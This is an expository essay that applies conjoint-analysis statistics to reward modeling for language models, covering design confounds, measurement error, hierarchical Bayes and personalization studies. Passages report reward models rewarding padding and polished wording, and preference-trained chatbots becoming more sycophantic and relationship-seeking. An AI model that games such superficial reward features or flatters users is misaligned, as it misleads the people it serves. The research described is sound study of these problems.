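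In a fixed design, many questions are about phones that the respondent would never buy. Adaptive surveys base later questions on earlier answers. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version. Respondents first put together their ideal product, with a price on each feature. They then say which of several similar products they would consider, and which levels they find essential or unacceptable. Finally, they choose among the remaining products in a knockout tournament. These products are all close to something the respondent might buy, so the choices are difficult and informative. In earlier studies, surveys of this type predicted better than fixed ones.

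Adaptive questions can bias the results if the analysis ignores how the questions were chosen. Suppose everyone is indifferent between brands X and Y, so every answer is a coin flip, and the survey asks a second brand question only of people who first picked X. Half of the respondents then pick X 0 percent of the time, a quarter pick it 50 percent of the time and a quarter 100 percent. The average is 37.5 percent, although the true rate is 50. Pooling all the answers gives 50 percent. Similarly, fitting a correct choice model to all the answers, including those that determined later questions, avoids the bias.

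### When part-worths do not add

Luce and Tukey's 1964 paper on conjoint measurement worked out what must be true of people's preferences for attributes to add. If someone prefers the large screen to the small one at one price, they must prefer it at every price. A further condition, double cancellation, involves three levels of each attribute. Call three screens a, b and c, and three batteries x, y and z. Someone who likes (a, y) at least as much as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as much as (c, y), must also like (a, z) at least as much as (c, x). Under additivity this follows from adding the two inequalities:

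a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y, so a + z ≥ c + x

If two more technical conditions hold, rank orders like these are enough to put both attributes on numerical scales whose sum reproduces the ranking. But the conditions don't allow for random error, and real respondents contradict themselves, so applied researchers mostly assume additivity.

An interaction, in which the value of one attribute depends on another, can make predictions wrong without showing up in the data. Suppose a phone can have any combination of a bigger battery, a fast charger and a gold finish. A respondent values the battery and the charger at 2 each, but having both is also worth 2, because either one solves the problem of running out of power. The gold finish is worth nothing. An orthogonal design needs only four of the eight possible phones.

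| Phone | In the survey | True utility | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extras | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Battery and charger | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Battery and gold | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Charger and gold | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Battery only | No | 2 | 1 |
| Charger only | No | 2 | 1 |
| Gold only | No | 0 | 1 |
| All three | No | 2 | 3 |

The additive model gives each feature a part-worth of 1. It fits every phone in the survey exactly but mispredicts every other phone. The gold finish gets the same part-worth as the battery because, in this design, it appears exactly when a phone has one of the two power features but not both. A larger survey could detect the interaction, but the number of parameters grows quickly when interactions are included. For the 162 phones, allowing every pair of attributes to interact adds 32 parameters to the original nine.

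### Screening rules and ignored attributes

Adding part-worths also assumes that enough of one desirable attribute can make up for a lack of another. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, allowed for people who rule some products out first. In their model, a person chooses only among the products that pass the screen, according to the usual random utility model. A conjunctive screen requires a product to be acceptable on every attribute the person screens on, while a disjunctive screen requires only one. In a conjoint study of cameras, they estimated that 92 percent of respondents screened on at least one attribute. The conjunctive version fitted the data better than the disjunctive one.

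Suppose someone refuses to pay more than $800 for a phone. An additive model might represent this as a part-worth of −3 for a price of $900. If a $900 phone's other features beat its rival's by 5, the model predicts an 88 percent chance that this person will buy it, when the true chance is zero. If the survey contains no phones that good, a strict refusal and a strong dislike produce nearly the same choices. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* points out that earlier research on choice designs assumed that people consider every option, and develops designs for people who screen first.

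A respondent may also ignore an attribute, which gives it a part-worth near zero. That estimate is correct if the respondent doesn't care about storage, for example, but misleading if they skipped the storage line to finish the survey sooner and would check it before buying. The choices look the same in both cases. According to Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues, researchers have noticed that people often rush through standard choice-based surveys and rely on shortcuts. An annotator who compares two long answers without checking the facts creates the same problem for a reward model, because factual accuracy then appears to matter little in the data.

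### Between and beyond the tested levels

The survey provides no part-worth for a level that nobody tested. Suppose it used prices of $400, $600 and $800, and the part-worths were 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4. To predict choices at other prices, the analyst has to draw a line or curve through these points. The table shows three reasonable ways to do this for a phone whose other features have part-worths totaling 2, competing against a rival with a utility of 0.

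| Method | Share at $700 | Share at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting straight line | 80% | 40% |
| Straight segments between points, with the last one extended | 82% | 23% |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 84% | 8% |

The three methods predict similar shares between the tested prices. At $1,000, however, one predicts five times the share of another, and the data are not enough to determine which is right. If many buyers refuse to pay more than $900, all three predictions may be too high. Practitioners usually try to avoid this problem by testing a range that includes anything the client might sell. But very wide ranges produce more questions in which one option is clearly better, and the answers to those reveal less about buyers' preferences.

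A reward model's developers cannot set the range in the same way, because the policy can write answers longer than any the annotators compared. The scores of those answers depend on how the network happens to extrapolate from the shorter ones.

### How consistent the answers are

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured how often respondents give the same answer when a question is repeated. They reran eight published political science studies, on subjects such as immigration and housing, with 3,289 new respondents. After five questions, each respondent saw the first question again with the two profiles in the opposite order. The share who gave the same answer ranged from 73 to 81 percent across the studies and averaged 77 percent. None of the 9,472 people in the project reported noticing a repeated question.

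If each answer has a probability τ of misreporting a fixed preference, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Agreement of 75 percent implies an error rate, τ, of about 0.15. This shrinks the measured effect of an attribute on choice shares to 1 − 2τ, or 70 percent, of its true size, so a measured effect of 10 percentage points is really about 14. Measured differences between groups can be too small or too large, because some groups answer less consistently than others. When Clayton and colleagues corrected for this, about 82 percent of the differences between groups grew, 12 percent shrank and 5 percent changed sign.

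They also estimated consistency without using the repeated question. They plotted the agreement rate between people's answers to two questions against the number of attributes on which the questions differed, and extended the line to zero differences. In all eight studies the estimate was close to the direct measurement, so the extrapolation worked.

Clayton and colleagues found that people's consistency hardly depended on how different the profiles were, except in artificially extreme cases. This is hard to reconcile with the logit model, in which people contradict themselves when the options are close but rarely when one is much better. If the error rate is always 15 percent, an option that everyone prefers will still get only 85 percent of the recorded choices. In a logit model, 85 percent corresponds to a utility gap of 1.7, however large the real gap is.

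Whether to correct for these errors depends on the purpose. A sales forecast should include them if shoppers are as inconsistent as survey respondents. A reward model's developers usually want the settled preference, since they have no reason to teach a policy the annotators' mistakes. They could measure the error rate in the same way, by repeating some comparisons with the order reversed.

### Changing the question

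Researchers can also try to get answers that fit the model better, instead of correcting the answers afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of short routes for a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Under one model, people prefer the route that earns more points. Under another, they prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible decisions. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can earn more points than the other route but also have more regret.

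Showing people each route's points or regret moved their preferences toward the corresponding model, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves had a similar effect, in groups of 10. When people learned the method in one game and then judged routes in another, only the points training carried over. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted answers toward the points model, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them toward the regret model. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly shifted answers toward the regret model instead.

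People trained to count points gave answers that fitted the points model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this because they had set the true rewards themselves, which nobody can do for real annotators. They also note that the competing models are mostly the same when people judge single chatbot answers. The results on wording are still relevant there, because every annotation project has to ask its annotators a question.

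### When length takes credit for correctness

Most of the responses that a reward model learns from don't come from a designed experiment, so length and correctness may be correlated in them. Suppose annotators give correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0, so they prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 88 percent of the time. If the longer answer is the correct one in every training pair, the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

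| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Long correct answer beats short incorrect one | Short correct answer beats long incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models fit the training data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not tell them apart.

If 950 out of 1,000 pairs set a long correct answer against a short incorrect one, and the other 50 set a short correct answer against a long incorrect one, a logit model can separate the weights on length and correctness. But it needs about five times as many comparisons as a balanced design to estimate the weight on correctness equally precisely.

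That assumes the model can detect which answer is correct. A neural network can easily measure length but may be unable to check facts. Suppose it cannot detect correctness at all, and the longer answer is correct in 80 percent of pairs. The longer answer then wins 73 percent of the comparisons, and the network gives length a weight of about 1.0. Here, too, more data of the same kind will not remove the error.

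Developers cannot simply remove length from the reward, because some of the apparent preference for length is real, and it differs from person to person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* compared people's ratings of AI responses with their comments, and detected praise for detail from 32 percent of participants and for brevity from 12 percent. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

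### Editing responses to break the correlation

If the data contain no long, bad answers, developers can make some. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to suggest which features of a response a reward model was rewarding. To test a suggestion, another model added the feature to the lower-scoring of two responses and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the suggestion was right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

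For one reward model based on Mistral 7B, this process found six suspicious features, including padding, polished language and repetition of the user's details. In one example, a prediction of "around 70% accuracy" became "an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which sounds more expert but means the same thing.

He and colleagues then added one of these features to the losing response in human comparisons. In the new pairs, the padded or polished response is the worse one, so the reward model can no longer rely on padding or polish. They trained three reward models on such pairs and compared them with models trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models are misled by superficial features.

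| Reward model | Before | More ordinary data | Edited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

All three models improved most with edited responses, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each improvement. The edited data changed accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, by less than two percentage points.

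The method also depends on deciding which features are superficial. One of the six was the use of precise uncertainty ranges, which are misleading when invented but improve an answer when justified. A reward model that learns to penalize all such ranges will penalize the justified ones too.

### Fitting weights to rubric scores

A reward model can also start from an explicit list of attributes. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty and helping with harmful acts. They used 89 of the items, since many of the others rarely appeared in their data. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores on these items. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings of responses, much as a conjoint analyst estimates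 part-worths from choices, but the rankings came from the language models they were training, not from people.

Choosing the items raised problems familiar from conjoint studies. For instance, feedback can be too harsh or too gentle, so the best score on a single harshness scale would be in the middle. Gaebler and colleagues used a separate item for each fault, so a higher score always means more of that fault.

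The advantage of this approach is that developers can read the weights. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers changed the weight to a penalty and trained on the new reward. The resulting model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This held even for arguments, a type of text they had left out of training.

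In another experiment, they deliberately biased the preference labels toward job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so a weighted sum of its items could barely represent the bias.

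A weighted sum is also additive, so it represents screening rules poorly. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, the trained models became more helpful and also more harmful. A developer who wants to rule out dangerous help, however good the rest of the answer is, would need an enormous penalty or a separate filter. Gaebler and colleagues trained the models only on the best of a fixed set of responses, so their experiments do not show how well the rubric would work if a policy were optimized against it.

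### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also choose informative comparisons from responses they already have. Shen and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to do this. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of numerical features, so the information formula from conjoint design applies, with features in place of attributes. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets, with responses from three language models. For the same number of labels, D-optimal selection generally produced more accurate rankings than the other rules, with less variation between runs. However, another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments did not test how well the rule works when human labels are inconsistent.

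Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong goal because it reduces uncertainty about the weights whether or not that uncertainty affects which response wins. Suppose one pair's reward difference lies somewhere between 1 and 5, and another's lies between −0.2 and 0.3. The first is much less certain, but its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method concentrates on pairs like the second, and in their experiments it needed fewer labels than existing methods. This makes sense if the reward model only has to rank responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of reward differences, so a label on the first pair is useful too.

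Other experiments cast doubt on whether careful selection is worth the effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that some established methods did worse than random selection because they chose pairs of good responses that differed too little in quality. Methods that chose pairs with large differences did better, which is nearly the opposite of Zhao and Jun's advice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then pairs with a large difference in reward. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was with a small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability after training on random pairs. Oh and colleagues did not test D-optimal design, and their models had at most 7 billion parameters.

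Optimal design also has a theoretical weakness when the model is a deep network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical survey, notes that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are. Selection rules also can't choose a combination that is missing from the pool, so if the policy never writes a long, confident, wrong answer, someone has to create one.

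### Does a text have attributes?

These remedies all treat a text as a bundle of attributes, and a fair objection is that a text has no natural list of them. Lists of product attributes are incomplete too, but conjoint respondents see only the listed attributes, so an unlisted one cannot vary along with price and distort price's part-worth. Annotators read the whole text, so an unlisted attribute can still influence their choice, and the fitted model then attributes its effect to whichever listed attribute tends to accompany it.

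A network's learned features can replace a written list of attributes, and Shen and colleagues suggest that their method works because these features are already nearly suitable for a weighted sum. But if no feature indicates whether a claim is true, no choice of comparisons will train the model to reward truth. A rubric can include truth as a criterion, which helps if the judge can check it.

He and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a fixed list of attributes misses. For the FsfairX reward model, explanations drawn from such a list passed the editing test in both directions 21 percent of the time. GPT-4o, free to name any feature, reached 36 percent, and the best specially trained explainer reached 48 percent. Open-ended descriptions therefore captured more of what affected the scores, but even the best explainer failed in at least one direction 52 percent of the time.

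Even with an incomplete list of attributes, developers can run a check that is routine in conjoint design. They can score the training responses for length, accuracy and tone, measure how strongly these are correlated, and count the comparisons that pair a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one. If there are hardly any, the reward model's preference between two such answers is based on little evidence.

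## Pooled estimation: predicting people from few answers

The phone maker could estimate one set of nine part-worths for the average buyer, or a separate set for each buyer. Separate sets are more useful because they show which buyers want a cheap phone with a headphone jack and which would pay for storage. But one person gives little data. Allenby and Rossi note in *Hierarchical Bayes Model* that respondents often tire after 15 to 20 conjoint answers, and that few product categories offer more than 20 purchases per person.

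Nine numbers are a lot to estimate from 15 choices. If a respondent picks the larger screen every time, ordinary maximum likelihood gives screen size an infinite part-worth, since a larger number always fits slightly better. Giving everyone the same nine numbers avoids this but ignores the differences between buyers. Hierarchical Bayes is a compromise that estimates each person's part-worths from both that person's answers and everyone else's.

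### A model with two levels

At the lower level, each person n has their own list of part-worths β(n) and chooses according to the logit formula:

P(n picks i) = exp(x(i)·β(n)) / Σ exp(x(j)·β(n)), summed over the options

Here x(i) describes the attribute levels of option i, and x(i)·β(n) is the sum of the person's part-worths for those levels. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all of the person's answers, and it measures how well a particular β(n) explains those answers.

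At the upper level, everyone's part-worths come from a population distribution, usually a normal one:

β(n) ~ Normal(b, W)

The list b contains the average part-worths, and the matrix W contains their variances and covariances. The analyst knows neither in advance and estimates both along with the individual part-worths. No simple formula gives the answer, so a computer draws samples by repeating three steps:

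1. For each person, propose a small random change to β(n). Accept it if the new values are more probable, given the person's answers and the current population distribution. If they are less probable, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old one.
2. Draw a new b close to the average of everyone's current part-worths.
3. Draw a new W based on how widely those part-worths currently spread around b.

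After thousands of rounds, the draws settle into a stable pattern. The analyst discards the early rounds and averages each person's remaining draws to get that person's estimate.

The covariances in W also let an answer about one attribute inform the estimate for another. Suppose the values people place on a bigger battery and on fast charging have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. If someone's estimated value for the bigger battery is 1 above average, the model estimates their value for fast charging at 0.6 above average before they answer any question about charging.

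### How far estimates move toward the mean

For a single part-worth with roughly normal errors, the result is close to

estimate = b + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] · (raw estimate − b)

where τ² is the variance of the part-worth in the population and s² is the error variance of the raw estimate, which uses the person's answers alone. The fraction in brackets is the weight on the person's own data. Statisticians call the pull toward the mean shrinkage.

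Suppose the population mean is 0, the population variance is 1, and someone's own answers suggest a part-worth of +3. If the error variance is 4, the weight is 1/5 and the estimate becomes 0.6. With four times as many answers, the error variance falls to 1 and the estimate becomes 1.5. The last three columns of the table give the average squared error across the population for three ways of estimating part-worths.

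| Error variance | Raw +3 becomes | Raw estimates | Same mean for everyone | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

Shrinkage has the lowest average error in every row. But when the personal data are as noisy as in the first row, it is only slightly better than giving everyone the mean. It is also least accurate for people with unusual tastes. In the first row, someone whose true part-worth is +3 gets an estimate of 0.6 on average.

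In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) tested how few answers the method needs. They randomly deleted some of people's responses to a full set of profiles and estimated the part-worths from the rest. The method could still recover how people's tastes differed and estimate part-worths for individuals, even when each person had too few answers left for ordinary least squares to work.

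They also analyzed how to divide a fixed budget between respondents and questions. When everyone sees the same profiles, asking more people fewer questions is better if tastes vary a lot compared with the noise in the answers. Suppose a part-worth has a population variance of 1 and each answer measures it with an error variance of 4. With N people giving k answers each, the estimated population mean has a variance of (1 + 4/k)/N. Collecting a thousand answers from 200 people instead of 50 lowers this variance from 0.024 to 0.009, but it makes the estimates for each person less precise because each gives only 5 answers instead of 20.

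Borrowing from other people's answers helps less when each person has already given many. In the case study *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis* (1989), each respondent judged 18 profiles, and two methods of pooling information predicted no better than analyzing each respondent separately. The study predates hierarchical Bayes conjoint methods.

The results also depend on the assumed shape of the population distribution. Chen (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, observes that the distribution of consumer preferences often has several peaks. If half of buyers value a headphone jack at +2 and half at −2, a single normal distribution fitted to them peaks at 0. The model then pulls each buyer's estimate toward indifference, even though no buyer is indifferent.

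### One score for people who disagree

Most reward models leave out the lower level and fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons. This function can differ from the population's average utility and can even have the opposite sign.

Suppose a chatbot can add a joke to an answer or leave it out. Leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. The joke has a utility of +1 for 70 percent of users and −10 for the other 30 percent. The first group picks the joke 73 percent of the time and the second group almost never, so the joke wins 51 percent of comparisons. The pooled model therefore gives the joke a slightly positive score, but the joke's mean utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

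| Utility for the 30 percent | Joke's share of choices | Pooled score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| −3 | 53% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| −10 | 51% | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| −100 | 51% | 0.05 | −29.3 |

Once someone always rejects the joke, disliking it more has no further effect on the data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example and derives a more general result for normally distributed features. The pooled model recovers a weighted average of people's part-worths, with each person weighted by the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons. This is the same factor that measures how much a survey question reveals. People who are nearly certain of their choices therefore get less weight than people who are nearly indifferent.

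Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. A developer who thinks every user should have one vote may be content with the 51 percent. Mean utility also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Since choices can't separate strength from consistency, the figure of −2.3 is meaningful only if everyone's random errors have the same scale.

### How a third answer can reverse the order

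With more than two options, a pooled model can also contradict the majority. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Anand Siththaranjan and others that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by the Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

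This happens because maximum likelihood adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair appears equally often in the data, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options by total wins.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two answers 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 percent. The fitted model therefore scores B above A and predicts that B will beat A in 58 percent of comparisons, although it actually wins 40 percent. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first. The model's order of A and B depends on which other answers are in the training data, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

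### Estimating the average preference

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function so that it only counts how often the reward model ranks the chosen response higher, whereas ordinary training fits the model to the choice probabilities.

The sign estimator assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the mean. For every person whose utility difference between two responses is above the mean by some amount, another person's is below it by the same amount. If the mean difference is zero, such a pair of people will, on average, choose each response half the time. A positive mean raises everyone's probability of choosing the first response, so it wins a majority. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher mean utility, and a reward model that agrees with the majority on every pair ranks responses correctly.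 The normal distributions of most hierarchical Bayes and mixed logit models satisfy the assumption. The joke example doesn't, and the sign estimator would also favor the joke because it wins 51 percent of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a summary of a real person's answers to a long survey, and judged pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and used the average as the correct answer. The standard method's estimate pointed 63 degrees away from this average and disagreed with it on about 12 percent of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these errors to 41 degrees and 8 percent, although the simulated population was not symmetric. However, the theoretical bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight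 times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, assume instead that people agree about which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. Direct preference optimization has a fixed multiplier β that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution's shape during training:

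P(A over B) = average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Because β is always positive, the model can't represent people who want opposite things. It would treat people who hate the joke as people who like it a little but answered by mistake. Training also doesn't use information about who gave each answer, so a wide spread in β may reflect differences between prompts rather than between people.

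Imai and colleagues tried two distributions for β on three datasets, including PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of a model without preference training. The table shows how often the trained models won.

| Dataset and base model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
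| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere. The gamma version had the largest gains but lost 11 and 17 points on the Anthropic data, where the spread in β became small during training. With almost no spread, MixDPO should behave much like DPO, so these losses probably come from how the gamma version is fitted. An AI judge can't show whether the people who disagreed in the data would be happier with the new models.

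Response times offer direct evidence about the strength of preferences. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person deciding between two options keeps a running tally. It drifts toward the preferred option at a speed v, the utility difference, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the tally reaches +b or −b. The choice probabilities follow the two-option logit formula, and the average decision time is

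average time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

With b set to 1/2, the users who mildly like the joke take 0.23 time units on average, while those who hate it take 0.05. The quick refusals show that the minority's preference is much stronger.

Simple averages over the pooled data can't make use of this. For one person, v equals b times the average choice (+1 or −1) divided by the average time, but the same calculation on the pooled joke data gives +0.07. Echenique and colleagues instead derived a weight for each response time. Multiplying every choice by its weight and averaging the results gives the correct mean utility as the data grow, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The method requires everyone to have the same b, because otherwise a cautious person who waits for more evidence would look like someone with a weak preference.

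They tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the same direction as the average of people's separately estimated preferences. Ordinary logit scored 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little error to correct. With chatbot answers, annotators would spend much of the response time reading, and a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the annotator likes it.

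Response times may also help a model adapt to new people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained GPT-2 to predict people's choices between pairs of foods from a few of their earlier choices. They had data from 42 participants and held some of them out of training. With 16 earlier choices as examples, accuracy on the held-out participants was 63.1 percent without response times and 70.5 percent with them. With four examples, it was 58.1 and 60.5 percent.

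### Tests of personalization with real users

If developers know who gave each answer, they can try to predict individuals, as hierarchical Bayes does. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tested how much personal information helps, using 1,396 PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Participants first rated how important seven attributes were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four AI models responded to the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every response.

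The study measured each attribute in three ways. The first used a single text feature, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factual and informative answers. The second combined all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' perceptions of the attribute. The third used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. With single features, participants who said an attribute mattered to them did not, on average, detectably favor responses with more of the matching feature. The average effect of stated priorities was 0.08 rating points with single features, 0.42 with the combined features, and 0.93 with other participants' perceptions. People seem to know what qualities they want, but most of the single text features did not capture those qualities.

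The researchers then predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation they had left out of the estimation. A pooled linear model with no information about the individual participant was right 65.8 percent of the time.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
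| Add personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add personal taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Written feedback was the only personal information with a confidence interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct that interval for the number of comparisons they ran. Personal feature weights improved predictions of the ratings themselves, but not of which response would win.

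Small gains in prediction could still matter to users, so it is useful to have a test in which people talk to the resulting models. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt
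- the 8-billion-parameter model after training on everyone's PRISM preferences
- the same model after training that also took account of who had expressed each preference

The last model represents each user by a learned vector that mixes components shared by all users, so each person's answers inform its estimates for others, somewhat as in hierarchical Bayes. Part of its training leaves out the user's identity, which gives it a default for users it hasn't seen.

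Participants preferred both preference-trained models to the other two. But the personalized model was only slightly better than the pooled one, even though it had learned from these same people's preferences. Some of their tastes may have changed in two years, which would reduce the benefit of personalization. Preference training also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that they could be harmful in the long run.

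### Why personal data helps less with chatbots

PRISM differs from a conjoint survey mainly in how much the subject varies. Its participants rated 21 responses each on average, about as many answers as a conjoint respondent gives before tiring. In a conjoint survey, every question is about the same kind of product, so an answer about one phone is good evidence about the next. Each PRISM participant's ratings came from a median of only six conversations, each about something different. The weight people gave to a feature changed with the request, and for most features these changes were at least as large as the stable differences between people.

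Conjoint researchers also vary the attributes deliberately. In PRISM, the differences between responses were whatever the AI models happened to produce. The models were instructed to stay under 50 words, which limited what researchers could learn from the ratings about each person's taste for length.

The third difference is the number of features. The phone study has nine part-worths and *Abstract Priorities* measured 12 text features, but Aouad and colleagues needed 2,880 numbers for each simulated person's utility function. Twenty-one ratings can't determine that many weights, so a personalized reward model has to rely heavily on what users have in common.

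The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how little we can learn about individuals from the PRISM data. When the researchers estimated each participant's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. In the formula, this correlation is the weight to give an estimate from half of the conversations. Using all six conversations raises the weight to about 0.04, so a raw estimate 3 points above the mean would shrink to 0.12 points above it. A participant would need roughly 140 conversations for their own data to get as much weight as the population mean.

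Participants did differ in some stable ways, most of all in how much weight they gave to length. On a standardized scale, this weight averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, only about 9 percent of participants prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. Even knowing each person's taste for length perfectly would therefore change few predictions about which answer wins. Personal data would matter more where people's preferences conflict, such as when they favor different brands or take opposite sides on a controversial question.

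These results don't rule out larger gains for a chatbot with hundreds of conversations per user. In PRISM, predictions did not clearly improve with more earlier conversations, but no participant had more than six.

### Simulated respondents

If people can't answer enough questions, a language model could answer for them. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six political science conjoint studies with simulated respondents. Each simulated respondent had the demographic profile of a real participant and saw the same options.

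With all five language models tested, the simulated respondents chose each attribute level about as often as people did. The direction of an attribute's effect was usually right, but its size was often wrong. Typical errors were more than 5 percentage points, and 5 points is about the size of the median effect in well-known conjoint experiments. Switching to a different language model often changed the results by more than sampling error could explain.

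None of the models matched individual participants' choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. The test is hard because, as Clayton and colleagues found, people gave the same answer to a repeated conjoint question only 77 percent of the time. Hung and colleagues used older and cheaper models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models may do better. But the models they tested may have seen the published results during training, and would then do worse in a new study.

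Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants and repeat the whole experiment. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones. But people's own earlier judgments predicted their individual judgments much better than the simulations did. The simulated users also raised different topics, were far more alike than real users, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. A developer could use such simulations to compare two chatbots overall, but would learn little about which users prefer which one.

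More personal information may improve predictions. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built simulated customers from individual Reddit users' past reviews and comments, and report that these predicted the users' preferences with 88 percent accuracy. This accuracy depends on how difficult the comparisons are, because almost anyone's choice between a good monitor and a bad one is easy to predict.

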